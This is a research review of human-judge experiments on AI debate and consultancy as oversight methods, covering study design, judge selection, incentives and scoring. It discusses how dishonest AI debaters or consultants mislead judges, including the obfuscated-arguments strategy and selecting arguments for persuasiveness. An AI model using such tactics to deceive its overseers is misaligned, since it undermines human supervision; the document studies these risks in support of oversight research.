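The dispute is partly about what a study is for. Assigned consultancy is a reasonable control in an experiment on how an opponent affects a judge's ability to detect lies. But a comparison with it can't show that anyone should replace ordinary use of a model with debate, because nobody would otherwise use a model that is wrong half the time.

### Two experiments against open consultancy

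Recchia and colleagues made the more practical comparison, with human judges and an AI that gave its own answers. They used open consultancy without Roger's training. Each question had two options and covered contract law, evidence law, surgery or Lojban, a constructed language that very few people can read.

The first experiment had 192 participants from Prolific, who answered four questions each. For each participant, the model's direct answer was right on exactly three of the four. Participants first guessed alone and were right 55% of the time. They then questioned GPT-3.5 freely, half after reading two AI-written arguments, one for each answer. Telling some participants about a possible bonus made no significant difference.

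Participants who saw no prepared arguments scored 69%, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by deferring. Those who saw both arguments scored 73%, not significantly different from deferring or from the other group.

Participants gave the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions that the model got wrong. Their combined accuracy of 71% implies that they gave the wrong answer on about 100 of the 576 questions that the model got right. They were about twice as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, but because the model was 75% accurate, they needed to be three times as likely to match its accuracy.

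Participants contributed little to 20 of the 72 successes, because GPT-3.5 supported the correct answer during the conversation, although it had given the wrong one when the researchers asked it directly. In 40 others, participants got the model to contradict itself or pieced together the correct answer from several lines of questioning. These participants did check the model's claims, but Recchia and colleagues doubt that their methods would work on a model that gave consistent answers.

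In an unplanned analysis, participants who read both arguments were more accurate on questions the model had got wrong (p < 0.001), without a matching loss on questions it had got right. Kenton and colleagues found a similar gain with AI judges, but with a loss where the model was right. The result is promising but needs replication in a new experiment, because the researchers found it by dividing up a null result. The same participants also gave less accurate probabilities overall, probably because trusting a model that is right three times in four tends to produce well-calibrated estimates.

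For the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues wanted judges who were more committed and had a real chance to check the AI's answers. They recruited 106 British freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. On each question, participants gave a probability, read GPT-4's written answer, gave a second probability, spent about 20 minutes researching online and then gave a third. They knew the AI was usually but not always right. Half also received six research questions that GPT-4 wrote to help them test its answer.

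The guidance did not help. Participants scored 73% with it and 74% without it (p = 0.19). In the first wave of 67 people, those with guidance did slightly but significantly worse (72% against 74%). The difference disappeared in the second wave of 39, for which the researchers had changed the instructions and the pay.

The quality of the guidance is one likely reason for the null result. An expert checked the six research questions written for each of the 12 questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly, and judged that, on average, only 39% of the research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. The null result therefore applies to mediocre guidance, and better research questions might still help.

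The ten people who worked without AI were not part of the randomised trial. Their average of 73% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so it can't show whether the AI's answers helped or hurt. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main trial. Someone with a web browser and enough skill could evidently answer the questions, which makes it less likely that participants failed only because the task was impossible.

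Recchia and colleagues wrote that they knew of no public test in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model as the consultant. Two 2026 studies come close to being counterexamples. Elasky and colleagues found gains over open consultancy, but with AI judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used human judges, but its baseline was assigned consultancy. Few studies have run the test at all, since most human studies did not compare their method with open consultancy.

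### Growing confidence in wrong answers

After 20 minutes of research, participants in the second experiment were more confident in the AI's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was of some use. But confidence in wrong answers should have fallen on average. Someone who weighs evidence well can be misled on a particular question, but over many wrong answers, the contrary evidence should outweigh the supporting evidence.

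Participants' notes suggest this happened because many of them treated the absence of a contradiction as confirmation. One found "no information which specifically disputed the answer" and was ready to call the AI 100% right. But a non-expert reading about surgery or the law of evidence will usually find no contradiction whether or not the answer is correct, so finding none should barely change their confidence in the answer.

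Recchia and colleagues attribute the pattern to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits an existing belief. This is plausible, but some of these questions may mislead people whether or not they have seen an AI's answer. Everyone in the randomised trial saw the AI's answer before starting the research. A third group that researched first and saw the answer afterwards would have separated the two explanations.

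Hiding the model's answer may not remove the bias, because a judge who is asked whether a model is safe can guess the model's answer and may start out believing it. Recchia and colleagues call this implicit consultancy. They suggest that some studies should show judges the model's default answer before a debate begins. If debate still helps these judges, the result is more likely to hold outside the laboratory. Studies without such a group could ask judges at the start which answer they think the model would give, which would be an easy but partial check.

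### The shortage of errors

Realistic comparisons need many questions because good models make few mistakes, and judges can only catch an error when the model gives a wrong answer. In 48 questions, a model that is 75% accurate gives 12 wrong answers, and one that is 95% accurate gives two or three. With only two, one badly worded question could decide the result. Adding judges doesn't solve this problem. The 106 participants made more than 1,200 judgments about GPT-4's wrong answers, but these covered the same 12 mistakes.

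The usual solution is to oversample errors, then reweight. The researcher runs the model on a large set of questions, keeps roughly equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and measures the judges' accuracy separately on each. If they are right with probability r when the model is right and with probability e when it is wrong, their accuracy with a model of accuracy m is

A = m × r + (1 − m) × e.

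The table shows why the two rates should be reported separately. The hypothetical values are r = 90% and e = 60% for the oversight method, and r = 95% and e = 25% for open consultancy.

| Model's accuracy | Errors in 48 questions | Oversight method | Open consultancy | Simple deference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, after oversampling | 24 | 75% | 60% | 50% |
| 75% | 12 | 82.5% | 77.5% | 75% |
| 95% | 2.4 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 95% |

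The method wins by 15 points in the oversampled study but loses by three with the most accurate model, where it also does worse than deference. In that last row, though, it accepts wrong answers to 2% of all questions, compared with 3.75% for open consultancy, and rejects twice as many correct answers. Overall accuracy combines the two kinds of mistake, so it doesn't show this tradeoff. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

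Oversampling a model's mistakes requires many questions with reliable answers. If the model is 95% accurate, a researcher needs about 480 questions to collect 24 mistakes. Oversampling also concentrates errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong on 2% of those questions, about nine of the model's 33 apparent mistakes will be correct answers, and judges who accept them will wrongly appear gullible. Experts should recheck every apparent mistake before it enters the study.

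Reweighting also assumes that judges behave the same way however often the model is wrong, which is probably false. Someone who sees a mistake on every second question will become suspicious, reject more correct and incorrect answers, and so catch more errors than they would in ordinary use. Telling judges that the model is usually right would misdescribe the sample, and they would soon notice if they got feedback after each question.

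A small extra group of judges who see the natural mix of answers can test this assumption. They will see too few errors to estimate e, but enough correct answers to estimate r. If judges in the oversampled group reject correct answers much more often than the extra group does, the mix has changed their behaviour and the reweighted result is unreliable. The problem matters less if developers plan to send human supervisors only the doubtful cases. As the defender of assigned consultancy pointed out in reply to Roger, this would bring the odds back towards even.

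### Can the AI mislead, and does it try?

Having equal numbers of right and wrong answers is of little use if judges can easily spot the wrong ones. In the New York University study, judges were right more often when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%). Michael and colleagues suspect that judges either caught GPT-4 in an obvious lie or got it to make a good case for the other side, and either would show that it was defending the wrong answer. When GPT-4 defended the right answer, judges got no such clear signal, so some doubt remained.

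GPT-4 was also poor at using evidence. It quoted the story less than half as densely as the human experts did, and in consultancy 26% of what it quoted repeated earlier quotations, against 2% for people. Its training to be helpful and honest may have made it worse at lying, and the researchers acknowledge that better prompts might have made it more deceptive.

The agent score difference does not correct for this. As a rough check, the share of judges who sided with the consultant can stand in for the judges' probabilities. GPT-4 consultants convinced judges 74% of the time when honest and 13% when dishonest, which gives log(0.74 / 0.13) = 1.74. Human consultants convinced judges about 88% of the time when honest, assuming honest and dishonest cases were equally common, and 40% when dishonest, which gives log(0.88 / 0.40) = 0.79. By this measure, consultancy looks more than twice as favourable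 to honesty with GPT-4, only because GPT-4 was bad at lying.

Based on the mistakes judges made with human experts, Michael and colleagues expect a more skilled AI to make consultancy worse and debate better, although they note that dishonest debaters would improve too. In 52% of the mistaken verdicts in human consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the mistaken verdicts in human debate, the honest debater had missed useful evidence.

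*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* tested that prediction. Khan and colleagues made the AI experts more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and having another model select the one most likely to convince a judge. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, accuracy rose with more persuasive debaters and fell with more persuasive consultants. If judges side with the consultant at rate h when it is right and d when it is wrong, accuracy in assigned consultancy is (1 + h − d) / 2. Accuracy fell because selecting for persuasiveness raised d more than h. If the consultant always won, accuracy would be 50%.

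Roger drew a different conclusion from the same data. Even after the selection, consultants remained more convincing when they argued for the truth, so a consultant free to choose its side would usually do best by being honest. Some narrowing of the gap between h and d is also unavoidable, because a consultant that already wins most of its honest cases has little room to improve.

Human judges working with the most persuasive experts were 88% accurate in debate and 78% accurate in assigned consultancy, compared with 60% without help. However, the trend as experts become more persuasive comes from AI judges. Kenton and colleagues looked for the same trend on a wider set of tasks and found that stronger debaters raised accuracy only slightly, mainly where the judge could not see the article.

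Researchers can use a pilot to measure how well their experts deceive judges. If judges reject wrong answers more easily than they accept right ones, as they did with GPT-4, the AI deceives too poorly for the study to test protection against deception. The researchers can then select among several candidate arguments, as Khan and colleagues did, use skilled people, or use a model without the usual honesty training.

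Even a persuasive liar may not use the strategy that most threatens debate. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described it in 2020 as the obfuscated-arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater presents a long argument that contains a flaw, but neither debater knows where the flaw is. Suppose the argument has 50 steps, one of them is wrong, and the judge has time to examine one. An honest opponent who has to guess will find the error 2% of the time. The judge can't reject every argument whose steps nobody has checked, because a sound argument for a difficult truth may look the same.

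Irving has written that later experiments on obfuscation were "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem", meaning too small or too insensitive, and that researchers so did too little detailed work on it. The choice of task probably contributed. In a debate about a short story, the honest debater can read the whole text and usually knows which passage exposes the lie. Obfuscation requires questions where an expert can be sure that a conclusion is wrong without being able to say which step fails, as can happen in a long calculation. A study without such questions can't show whether debate works against obfuscation, however many judges take part.

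The two debaters should also be copies of the same model, or close to it. Irving expects that a much stronger or very different debater could use arguments that its opponent can't answer. If the honest side loses such a match, the result may reflect only the difference in ability, which debate isn't meant to overcome in theory.

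## Who should the judges be, and what should they already know?

Calling judges "non-experts" describes only their knowledge of the subject. The study's result also depends on how well they judge arguments, what they already believe about the question, and how much practice they have had with the protocol. These properties vary separately, so a barrister may weigh arguments expertly, know nothing about surgery, hold a firm but mistaken view about a particular drug, and never have seen two AIs debate.

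The judges in a study may not match the people whose performance the researcher wants to predict, or the judges in one condition may not match those in another.

| Property | What a mismatch does | How to screen for it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject knowledge | Judges answer from memory, or can't follow the arguments | Similar questions that are not in the study |
| Skill at judging arguments | The result is too good or too bad for the intended supervisors | Practice debates with known answers |
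| Prior belief | The study measures learning when the real task is changing minds, or the reverse | An answer and a probability for each question before any AI output |
| Familiarity with the protocol | A difference in practice looks like a difference between methods | A record of earlier sessions, and equal practice with each method |

Researchers should measure judges' knowledge for each question, because people know some topics much better than others. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro and colleagues asked about ten scientific and technological developments. One question concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The wrong answer implied that nobody had built a reliable supersonic airliner, so a judge who remembered Concorde could reject it without reading the debate. The same judge might know nothing about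 mirror molecules, another of the ten topics.

A rule for excluding data is better if it doesn't depend on whether the judge's initial answer was right. For example, the researcher can exclude people who have studied or worked in the field. Dropping every question that a judge already answers correctly would be a mistake, because it would leave a sample with only wrong initial answers.

Skill is harder to screen for, because a short test can't reliably identify good judges. Suppose a researcher gives candidates eight practice debates and admits those who get at least seven right. The researcher would admit about 26% of candidates whose true accuracy is 70% and reject about 37% of those whose true accuracy is 84%. A test of this length can still estimate a group's average accuracy fairly well.

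### What a pool of skilled judges can show

The 19 participants in the New York University study were unusually well prepared. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, all with at least a year of competitive experience. Six were members of the research team, which raises a separate concern about whether they knew any answers. Three of those six had also debated competitively. The last participant was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal reasoning and argumentation. The judges also took turns as debaters, so they knew from experience how someone might defend a wrong answer.

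Michael and colleagues also trained their judges during the study. Judges saw the correct answer after each session, and the group met regularly to discuss wrong verdicts. Judges learned to ask a consultant to expand a particular quotation, and to offer their own version of the story and see whether the consultant could disprove it. With GPT-4, they found that asking for a summary of the whole story sometimes gave away the truth. The researchers wanted judges to be as effective as possible because they were trying to estimate how debate works when everyone plays well.

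Such a pool can show what a method achieves under favourable conditions. If judges like these had failed, ordinary raters would probably have failed too. Their success shows that people can use debate to find the right answer to this kind of question, but it doesn't show how often a rater with an hour's training would do so. Even these judges made basic mistakes. In 38% of the human debates they got wrong, they missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 25% they stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. Less experienced judges would probably make each of these mistakes more often.

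The two best judges made no errors in the 36 human debates they judged between them, and everyone in the top half of the pool scored at least 90%. Some of this spread is luck. The 154 human debates come to about eight per participant, and an average judge, who is right 84% of the time, would get eight out of eight about one time in four. The top two averaged 18 debates each, and an average judge would get 18 out of 18 only about 4% of the time. They were probably better than average, but their records can't show that they would never be fooled.

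Michael and colleagues fitted a statistical model that separates differences between judges from chance. Its estimates imply that a judge one standard deviation below average would be right in about 80% of human debates, and a judge one standard deviation above average in about 90%. The gap was far wider when GPT-4 acted as a consultant, at about 52% and 97%, though these estimates are rough because there were only 76 such sessions. They suggest that some judges had learned to catch GPT-4 lying and others had not, in which case the average accuracy of 80% in these sessions depended heavily on who was judging.

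Participants also had more practice with some methods than others. By the time the regular feedback meetings began, they had plenty of experience with human debates but were still learning to judge consultants and AIs. This may partly explain debate's ten-point advantage over consultancy in the human conditions. The advantage remained just significant (p = 0.049) after adjusting for who judged which sessions. That adjustment accounts for changes in the pool of judges, but not for individual judges improving over time.

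A researcher who wants to learn about ordinary raters has to recruit ordinary raters. The most useful study would include two groups, one trained like the New York judges and one drawn from the workforce that would do the judging in practice. If the method helps only the trained group, it may still be useful, but the developer would have to pay for training.

### Judges who already have an opinion

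Judges in the New York study began with almost no view about the stories, but real supervisors will often have opinions about medicine, economics or whether a model is safe. Michael and colleagues note that they did not test strong prior views.

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people about COVID-19, shortlisted 158, and ended up with 34 judges who held mainstream views and 34 sceptics. They defined sceptics as people who thought the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. The judges assessed factual claims about the disease before and after a debate or an assigned consultancy with GPT-4o.

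| Judges' general view | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Consultancy lowered the accuracy of mainstream judges and raised that of sceptical judges. Final accuracy was therefore 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy for mainstream judges (p < 0.01) and 4.7 points higher for sceptics (p = 0.2). This is weak evidence that debate works better for people with mainstream views. Rahman and colleagues tested whether debate's advantage differed between the groups and found no significant difference (p = 0.13). As described earlier, they had also selected the debate judges from the consultancy judges, who were practised by then.

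The two groups' initial scores point to a problem with the screening. Sceptics began only two to four points behind mainstream judges, so people's general views predicted poorly whether they would be right on a particular claim. For example, one true claim was that homemade cloth masks block viral particles less well than surgical masks. Someone who distrusts masks will readily agree with this, while a supporter of masks may hesitate. The survey sorted people by attitude, but a study of whether debate corrects false beliefs needs people who hold false beliefs about its questions.

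Judges in the consultancies easily gave up correct answers. In 76 sessions, a mainstream judge started with the right answer and met a consultant who argued against it. Only 39.5% of these judges still had the right answer at the end, compared with 60.9% of sceptics in the same position. Across both groups, judges switched to the opposing consultant's answer in about 60% of sessions. This counts against Rahman and colleagues' suggestion that disagreement often made judges resist, though the suggestion may hold for some people.

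### Balancing right and wrong beliefs

Carro and colleagues screened participants more directly. They wrote pairs of opposing general statements about each of their ten topics and grouped participants by which statement they believed. They aimed for equal numbers of people with correct and mistaken beliefs, and when one group was too large, they removed some of its members at random. Participants then chose between two more specific statements, read a debate between AIs or questioned an AI consultant, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant.

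The project recruited 507 people through Prolific. In the main comparison, 92 read a debate and 80 questioned a consultant. The rest took part in variations such as group discussions. Each person judged only one session, so nobody could learn from earlier ones. This removed the differences in practice that complicate the other two studies, but it may also have put consultancy at a disadvantage, because debate judges only had to read a three-round transcript, while consultancy judges had to think of good questions at their first attempt.

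Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change. The two groups started at different accuracy levels, which makes a direct comparison difficult.

People with the correct general belief improved from 61.7% to 70.2% accuracy after a debate, and those with the mistaken one improved from 20.0% to 44.4%. The second gain is less impressive than it looks, because the mistaken group would have done slightly better, at 50%, by flipping a coin. But guessing would have lowered the accuracy of the group that started with correct beliefs, which instead improved. The debates therefore seem to have given people some ability to tell the answers apart, even though their final accuracy was not far above chance.

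How often people changed their answers is more informative than the averages. The rates in this table are calculated from the figures in the two studies.

| Judges and method | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, mainstream judges, debate | 13% | 43% |
| COVID-19, mainstream judges, consultancy | 36% | 42% |
| Science and technology, debate | 11% | 35% |
| Science and technology, consultancy | 44% | 41% |

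In both studies, consultancy corrected about as many wrong answers as debate did. Debate did better because far fewer people gave up a right answer. This fits the earlier objection that half the judges in assigned consultancy hear only the wrong side.

Debate's advantage therefore depends on how many judges start out right. If a share s of them do, a fraction a of those abandon the right answer, and a fraction b of the others correct a wrong one, final accuracy is

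s(1 − a) + (1 − s)b.

With the rates from the science and technology questions, debate would beat consultancy by 2 points if 20% of judges started out right, by 14 points if half did, and by 26 points if 80% did. The methods and questions are the same in all three cases. The exact figures are uncertain because the calculation assumes that the two rates stay fixed as the mix of judges changes, and the rates themselves come from small groups. But if researchers report both rates, readers can estimate the result for a different group of supervisors.

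Researchers can calculate these rates only if they ask judges for an initial answer to the actual question. Judges' general beliefs are a poor substitute, even when researchers design the questions around them. Across the human experiments run by Carro and colleagues, people's general and specific beliefs matched only 67% of the time. However, people who give an initial answer may stick to it. Researchers can check for this by leaving out the initial question for a random part of the sample and comparing final accuracy between the two groups.

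### Can AI judges replace people?

AI judges are cheap. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 judgments from language models, compared with 507 from people. If models judged debates the way people do, researchers could test many more designs before paying any participants.

When the models in this study relied on their own beliefs, they answered about 80% of the questions correctly before seeing a debate. Of the five commercial models, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which was not quite significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model, fell from 72% to 48%.

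To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers instructed models to hold the false general view. The results depended on which model played the part.

| Judges with a mistaken general belief | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |

In consultancy, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 4 improved from 11% to 21%, while people with mistaken beliefs slipped from 37.5% to 34.4%. A researcher who had piloted the study with this model would have expected consultancy to correct misconceptions and debate to entrench them. The instructions may partly explain the difference. Unlike people who really held the beliefs, the model was told to answer from an assigned point of view, but also to revise that view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge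 that the model may have treated these instructions as conflicting.

Rahman and colleagues had more encouraging results when they gave GPT-4o the age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges. With these personas, it was 78.5% accurate after debates in which the debaters also knew the persona, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. Like people, every type of AI judge did better with debate than with consultancy. The researchers see this as a sign that AI judges could supervise other models.

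A stand-in for human participants should make the same mistakes as people, so being more accurate than they are counts against it. After debates, GPT-4o gave the same verdict as the human judge in 66% of sessions with a persona and 68% without one. Rahman and colleagues compared these figures with 50%, but two judges who are each usually right will agree more often than that even if their mistakes are unrelated. If their accuracies are p and q, the expected agreement is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which is about 61% with the persona and 58% without. GPT-4o's verdicts therefore gave only a little information about which debates would mislead people, and the personas did not add to it.

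AI judges may be more useful when the design hides a text they have never seen. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies missing information, which could explain why AI judges benefited in Khan and colleagues' earlier experiments. But researchers can't assume that a model lacks that information. Michael and colleagues point out that the stories they used are in the public domain and were probably in GPT-4's training data.

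A pilot with AI judges can still reveal faults in the materials, such as transcripts in which both debaters end up defending the same position, or a tendency to favour whichever side speaks last. Researchers shouldn't use it to predict how much people will benefit or to choose the number of participants. Before relying on AI judges for more than this, they should have several people judge the same debates and check whether an AI judge agrees with a person about as often as two people agree with each other.

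When a study is meant to test AI supervision, an AI judge is the right participant, and its accuracy matters directly. Michael and colleagues, for example, propose training an AI judge on human verdicts and then using it to train debaters, because people could never judge enough debates. People are still needed to show whether the human verdicts it learned from were any good.

### When experts should judge, and who certifies the answers

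Experts are the right judges when experts would do the supervising. If a company plans to have security engineers review AI-written code, a study with members of the public would underestimate what the reviewers can follow. It might also miss arguments that mislead only specialists, such as one that appeals to a familiar rule in a case where the rule doesn't apply. If the study uses engineers as judges, the AI must have an advantage over them on the study's tasks.

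Experts from another field are a useful compromise. A surgeon judging a dispute about contract law is used to weighing technical evidence but can't answer from memory. Michael and colleagues similarly recommend that future studies use skilled judges who are not experts in the subject and train them in how to state their confidence.

The expert who certifies the correct answer has a different job from the judge. Certifiers should have the full source material, as much time as they need and no exposure to the debate, since a persuasive AI might convince them too. The judge has to work under the limits being studied. If the same kind of person does both jobs with the same material and time, the answer key will be no more reliable than the judges.

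Better access to the material can substitute for greater expertise in the people who certify the answers. QuALITY bases its answers on three or five readers who had unlimited time with the story and needed no special training. When the judges are experts, the certifiers need a comparable advantage, such as weeks instead of hours, the ability to run the code, or knowledge of a later event that settled the question.

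The ceiling that Michael and colleagues estimated is less reliable because it came from ratings by their debaters. Each debater had just argued for one side and had then seen the official answer, and either experience could have influenced the rating. Independent readers would have given a more trustworthy estimate.

Carro and colleagues wrote their own statements from reliable sources, and no specialists in the subjects checked them. This affects how judges are classified as well as the scoring. For example, they treat as true the general statement that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs", and as false the opposing statement that nobody has yet achieved this. A specialist who takes "organ" to mean a complete working organ, ready for transplant, might well choose the second statement and be classified as misinformed. Non-experts are less likely to notice such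 problems, so a doubtful answer key can go unnoticed in a pilot with ordinary participants and cause trouble only when experts are the judges.

At least two qualified people should independently answer every question before the study begins, and the researcher should drop or rewrite any question they disagree on. Judges should also be able to mark a question as ambiguous. The qualified people can then re-examine those questions without knowing which method the judge used or which answer the judge chose.

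## What makes judges try, and report what they believe?

A well-chosen judge can still skim a debate, or read it closely and then report a probability that differs from what they believe. A judge who skims the transcript and enters 55% may be reporting their actual belief, while one who is nearly certain may enter 75% out of caution. A larger payment might stop the skimming but not the misreporting, so a study needs a separate remedy for each.

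### What low effort does to a comparison

Suppose attentive judges would be right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy, but 40% of the participants in each group click on an answer without reading and are right half the time. Debate then scores 0.6 × 84 + 0.4 × 50 = 70.4%, and consultancy scores 64.4%. The difference shrinks from ten points to six, so detecting it takes almost four times as many judgments, and if nobody reads, every method scores 50%.

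Inattention distorts a comparison between methods more when only one of them gives judges an answer to copy. For example, if an AI is right 85% of the time, attentive judges might score 90% with debate and 87% with open consultancy. If half the judges stop paying attention, those in open consultancy can accept the AI's answer and be right 85% of the time, so the group scores 86%. In a debate, inattentive judges have to guess between two answers, so the group scores 70%. Debate then appears 16 points worse than open consultancy instead of three points better. This result would be useful if the intended supervisors were equally careless, but it would mislead a developer who planned to employ trained reviewers.

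Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people choose how to use an AI's answer by weighing the effort each option takes against its benefits. Anything that makes checking easier, or raises the reward for it, should lead more people to check. On this account, explanations have often failed to reduce overreliance because reading them did not make the task easier.

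Oversight methods also differ in how much work the judge must do. In the New York University study, human debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average and human consultancies lasted four. A consultancy judge also had to draw out evidence that an opponent would have volunteered in a debate.

Researchers can test whether a result depends on how hard judges try by offering a larger reward for accuracy to a random subset of judges in every group. If the difference between methods changes substantially, it depends on effort. Researchers can also include a few debates in which a single quotation settles the question, because judges who get these wrong were probably not reading.

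### The New York scoring rule

Michael and colleagues gave each judge a score of

log2(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability that the judge gave to the correct answer at the end and t is the number of extra rounds the judge asked for. The best possible score is zero. A judge who enters 50% and stops immediately scores −1, and one who puts 99% on the wrong answer scores −6.64 before any penalty for extra rounds.

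This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the score is highest on average when judges report their true beliefs. If a judge believes that an answer has probability q of being correct and reports r, the expected score is

q log2(r) + (1 − q) log2(1 − r) − 0.05t.

The first two terms are greatest when r = q. The penalty does not depend on r, so it affects when a judge should stop but not what the judge should report. The table shows the expected score, before any penalty, for a judge who is 70% confident.

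| Reported probability | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 |
| 60% | −0.91 |
| 70% | −0.88 |
| 80% | −0.92 |
| 90% | −1.10 |
| 99% | −2.00 |

This judge loses 0.22 points by exaggerating to 90%. Reporting 60% or 80% loses the judge no more than 0.04 points, which is less than the penalty for one extra round. The rule therefore gives judges a strong reason to avoid wild exaggeration but only a weak reason to be precise.

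A judge benefits from more information if it improves their expected score by more than the penalty of 0.05 per round. If a judge's confidence rises from 70% to 80%, and they are right that often at each level, their expected score rises from −0.88 to −0.72. This gain of 0.16 is more than the penalty for three extra rounds. Michael and colleagues chose the penalty with a more confident judge in mind, since a judge at 90% benefits from another round even if it raises their confidence by only two percentage points.

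An undecided judge has less reason to continue. Moving from 50% to 60% confidence adds only 0.03 to the judge's expected score, and a single extra round gains more than its penalty only if it takes the judge past about 63%. Judges who consider only the next round may therefore give up when they are most uncertain, even if several more rounds would have settled the question.

The average score was −0.89 in human debates and between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three conditions, where judges would have scored better by entering 50% at the start and stopping. The penalty explains only part of this. In human consultancy, the penalty for four rounds was at most 0.20, so the judges' probabilities alone averaged −1.04 or worse, although 74% of their verdicts were right. A judge who had put 74% on the preferred answer every time would have averaged −0.83, so the shortfall must have come from overconfident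 mistakes.

A proper scoring rule cannot prevent overconfidence, because it rewards judges for reporting what they believe, whether or not their confidence is justified. In human debates, judges who reported at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time. Training and feedback are more likely to correct this than a different payment formula.

### Inattention and early stopping

Michael and colleagues paid their judges by the hour, whatever they scored, and used a leaderboard of average scores to motivate them. This may have worked well for competitive student debaters who knew each other, but strangers recruited online for a single session might not care how they rank.

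Ranking people also weakens the incentive to report honestly, because the scoring rule makes honesty the best strategy only for a judge who wants the highest average score. A judge who cares only about finishing first may prefer to gamble by overstating their confidence. Someone who is 70% confident in each of eight debates but reports 99% every time has about a 6% chance of being right in all eight. They would then get a nearly perfect score, which an honest judge with the same beliefs could not reach. Judges in all four conditions were overconfident when they reported more than 90%. Either gambling or sincere overconfidence would produce this pattern.

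Inattention contributed to 38% of the wrong verdicts in human debates, and stopping after one round contributed to 25%. In 8%, judges changed their preferred answer and immediately ended the debate, so neither side could respond to their new reasoning. There were about 24 wrong verdicts in total, so these percentages represent roughly nine, six and two debates. A debate could fall into more than one category.

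Michael and colleagues think judges stopped early because another round took time and effort, which the penalty calculation had ignored. They suggest requiring a second round and a further round after any change of mind, or increasing the reward for correct verdicts. Their figures cover only wrong verdicts, so they don't show how much either measure would help. If judges also reached a quarter of their correct verdicts after one round, stopping early would not be associated with mistakes. A pilot should compare the error rates of short and longer debates, or randomly require some judges to continue.

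### A bonus that participants could not aim for

Recchia and colleagues tested a financial incentive in their first experiment, in which people questioned GPT-3.5. Everyone received £18.16 and was eligible for a £6 bonus, but the researchers told only half the participants about the bonus. To decide who had earned it, they gave GPT-3.5 a transcript of each participant's conversation and told it to imitate that person's way of questioning. GPT-3.5 then answered 72 similar questions, on which it normally scored 75%. Participants earned the bonus only if GPT-3.5's accuracy rose by at least ten percentage points.

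Nobody earned the £6 bonus. The best result was 84.9%, just short of the required 85%, from a participant who had unusually long conversations. Knowing about the bonus had no detectable effect on participants' accuracy, their calibration or how far they moved towards the model's answer.

This is weak evidence about bonuses that participants can influence directly. A participant could answer every question correctly and earn nothing, because payment depended on how well a model could reuse the conversation on other questions. Participants had no practical way to tell which questioning style would help the model, or whether they were close to the target. Someone who expected a 5% chance of success would have valued the offer at 30 pence. The experiment also compared people who knew about the bonus with people who did not, so it could not show what a larger or more attainable reward would do.

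In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues offered the last 39 participants a more direct incentive of $15 for each correct answer on 45 questions, in addition to $17.50 for every question they completed. Accuracy in the group without research guidance was 74%, the same as in the first wave, which had no such bonus. Confidence in wrong answers still rose. The researchers also changed other instructions and did not randomly assign people to the two waves, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the bonus.

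The bonus also gave participants little reason to do more than accept the AI's answers. Copying an AI that was right 75% of the time would earn about $506 in bonuses, while doing enough research to reach 80% accuracy would earn about $540. At 20 minutes a question, earning the extra $34 would take 15 hours of research. Participants may still have worked hard because of the hourly value of the basic payment, or out of professional pride.

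### What different payments reward

Researchers studying decisions made with AI have used many payment schemes without establishing which ones work. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers on experiments with online workers. Bonuses appeared in 52 of them, but only 12 discussed how incentives might have affected the results, and five discussed how the researchers had explained the scheme to participants. The papers usually gave no reason for the amount paid. The few experiments that varied the stakes had mixed results. One found that rewards affected overreliance on the AI, and another found that the stakes had no effect on trust.

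The schemes in the review included a $5 bonus for accuracy above 65%, a few cents for each correct answer, and payments based on the Brier score, which depends on the squared error of a stated probability. The table compares versions of these that pay at most $5 for 20 questions, assuming a judge can either copy an AI and be right 75% of the time or do some real checking and be right 85% of the time.

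| Payment | Expected from copying | Expected from checking | Gain from checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat $5 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0.00 |
| $5 for at least 14 correct | $3.93 | $4.89 | $0.96 |
| $5 for at least 17 correct | $1.13 | $3.24 | $2.11 |
| $0.25 per correct answer | $3.75 | $4.25 | $0.50 |
| Brier-type scoring rule | $4.06 | $4.36 | $0.30 |

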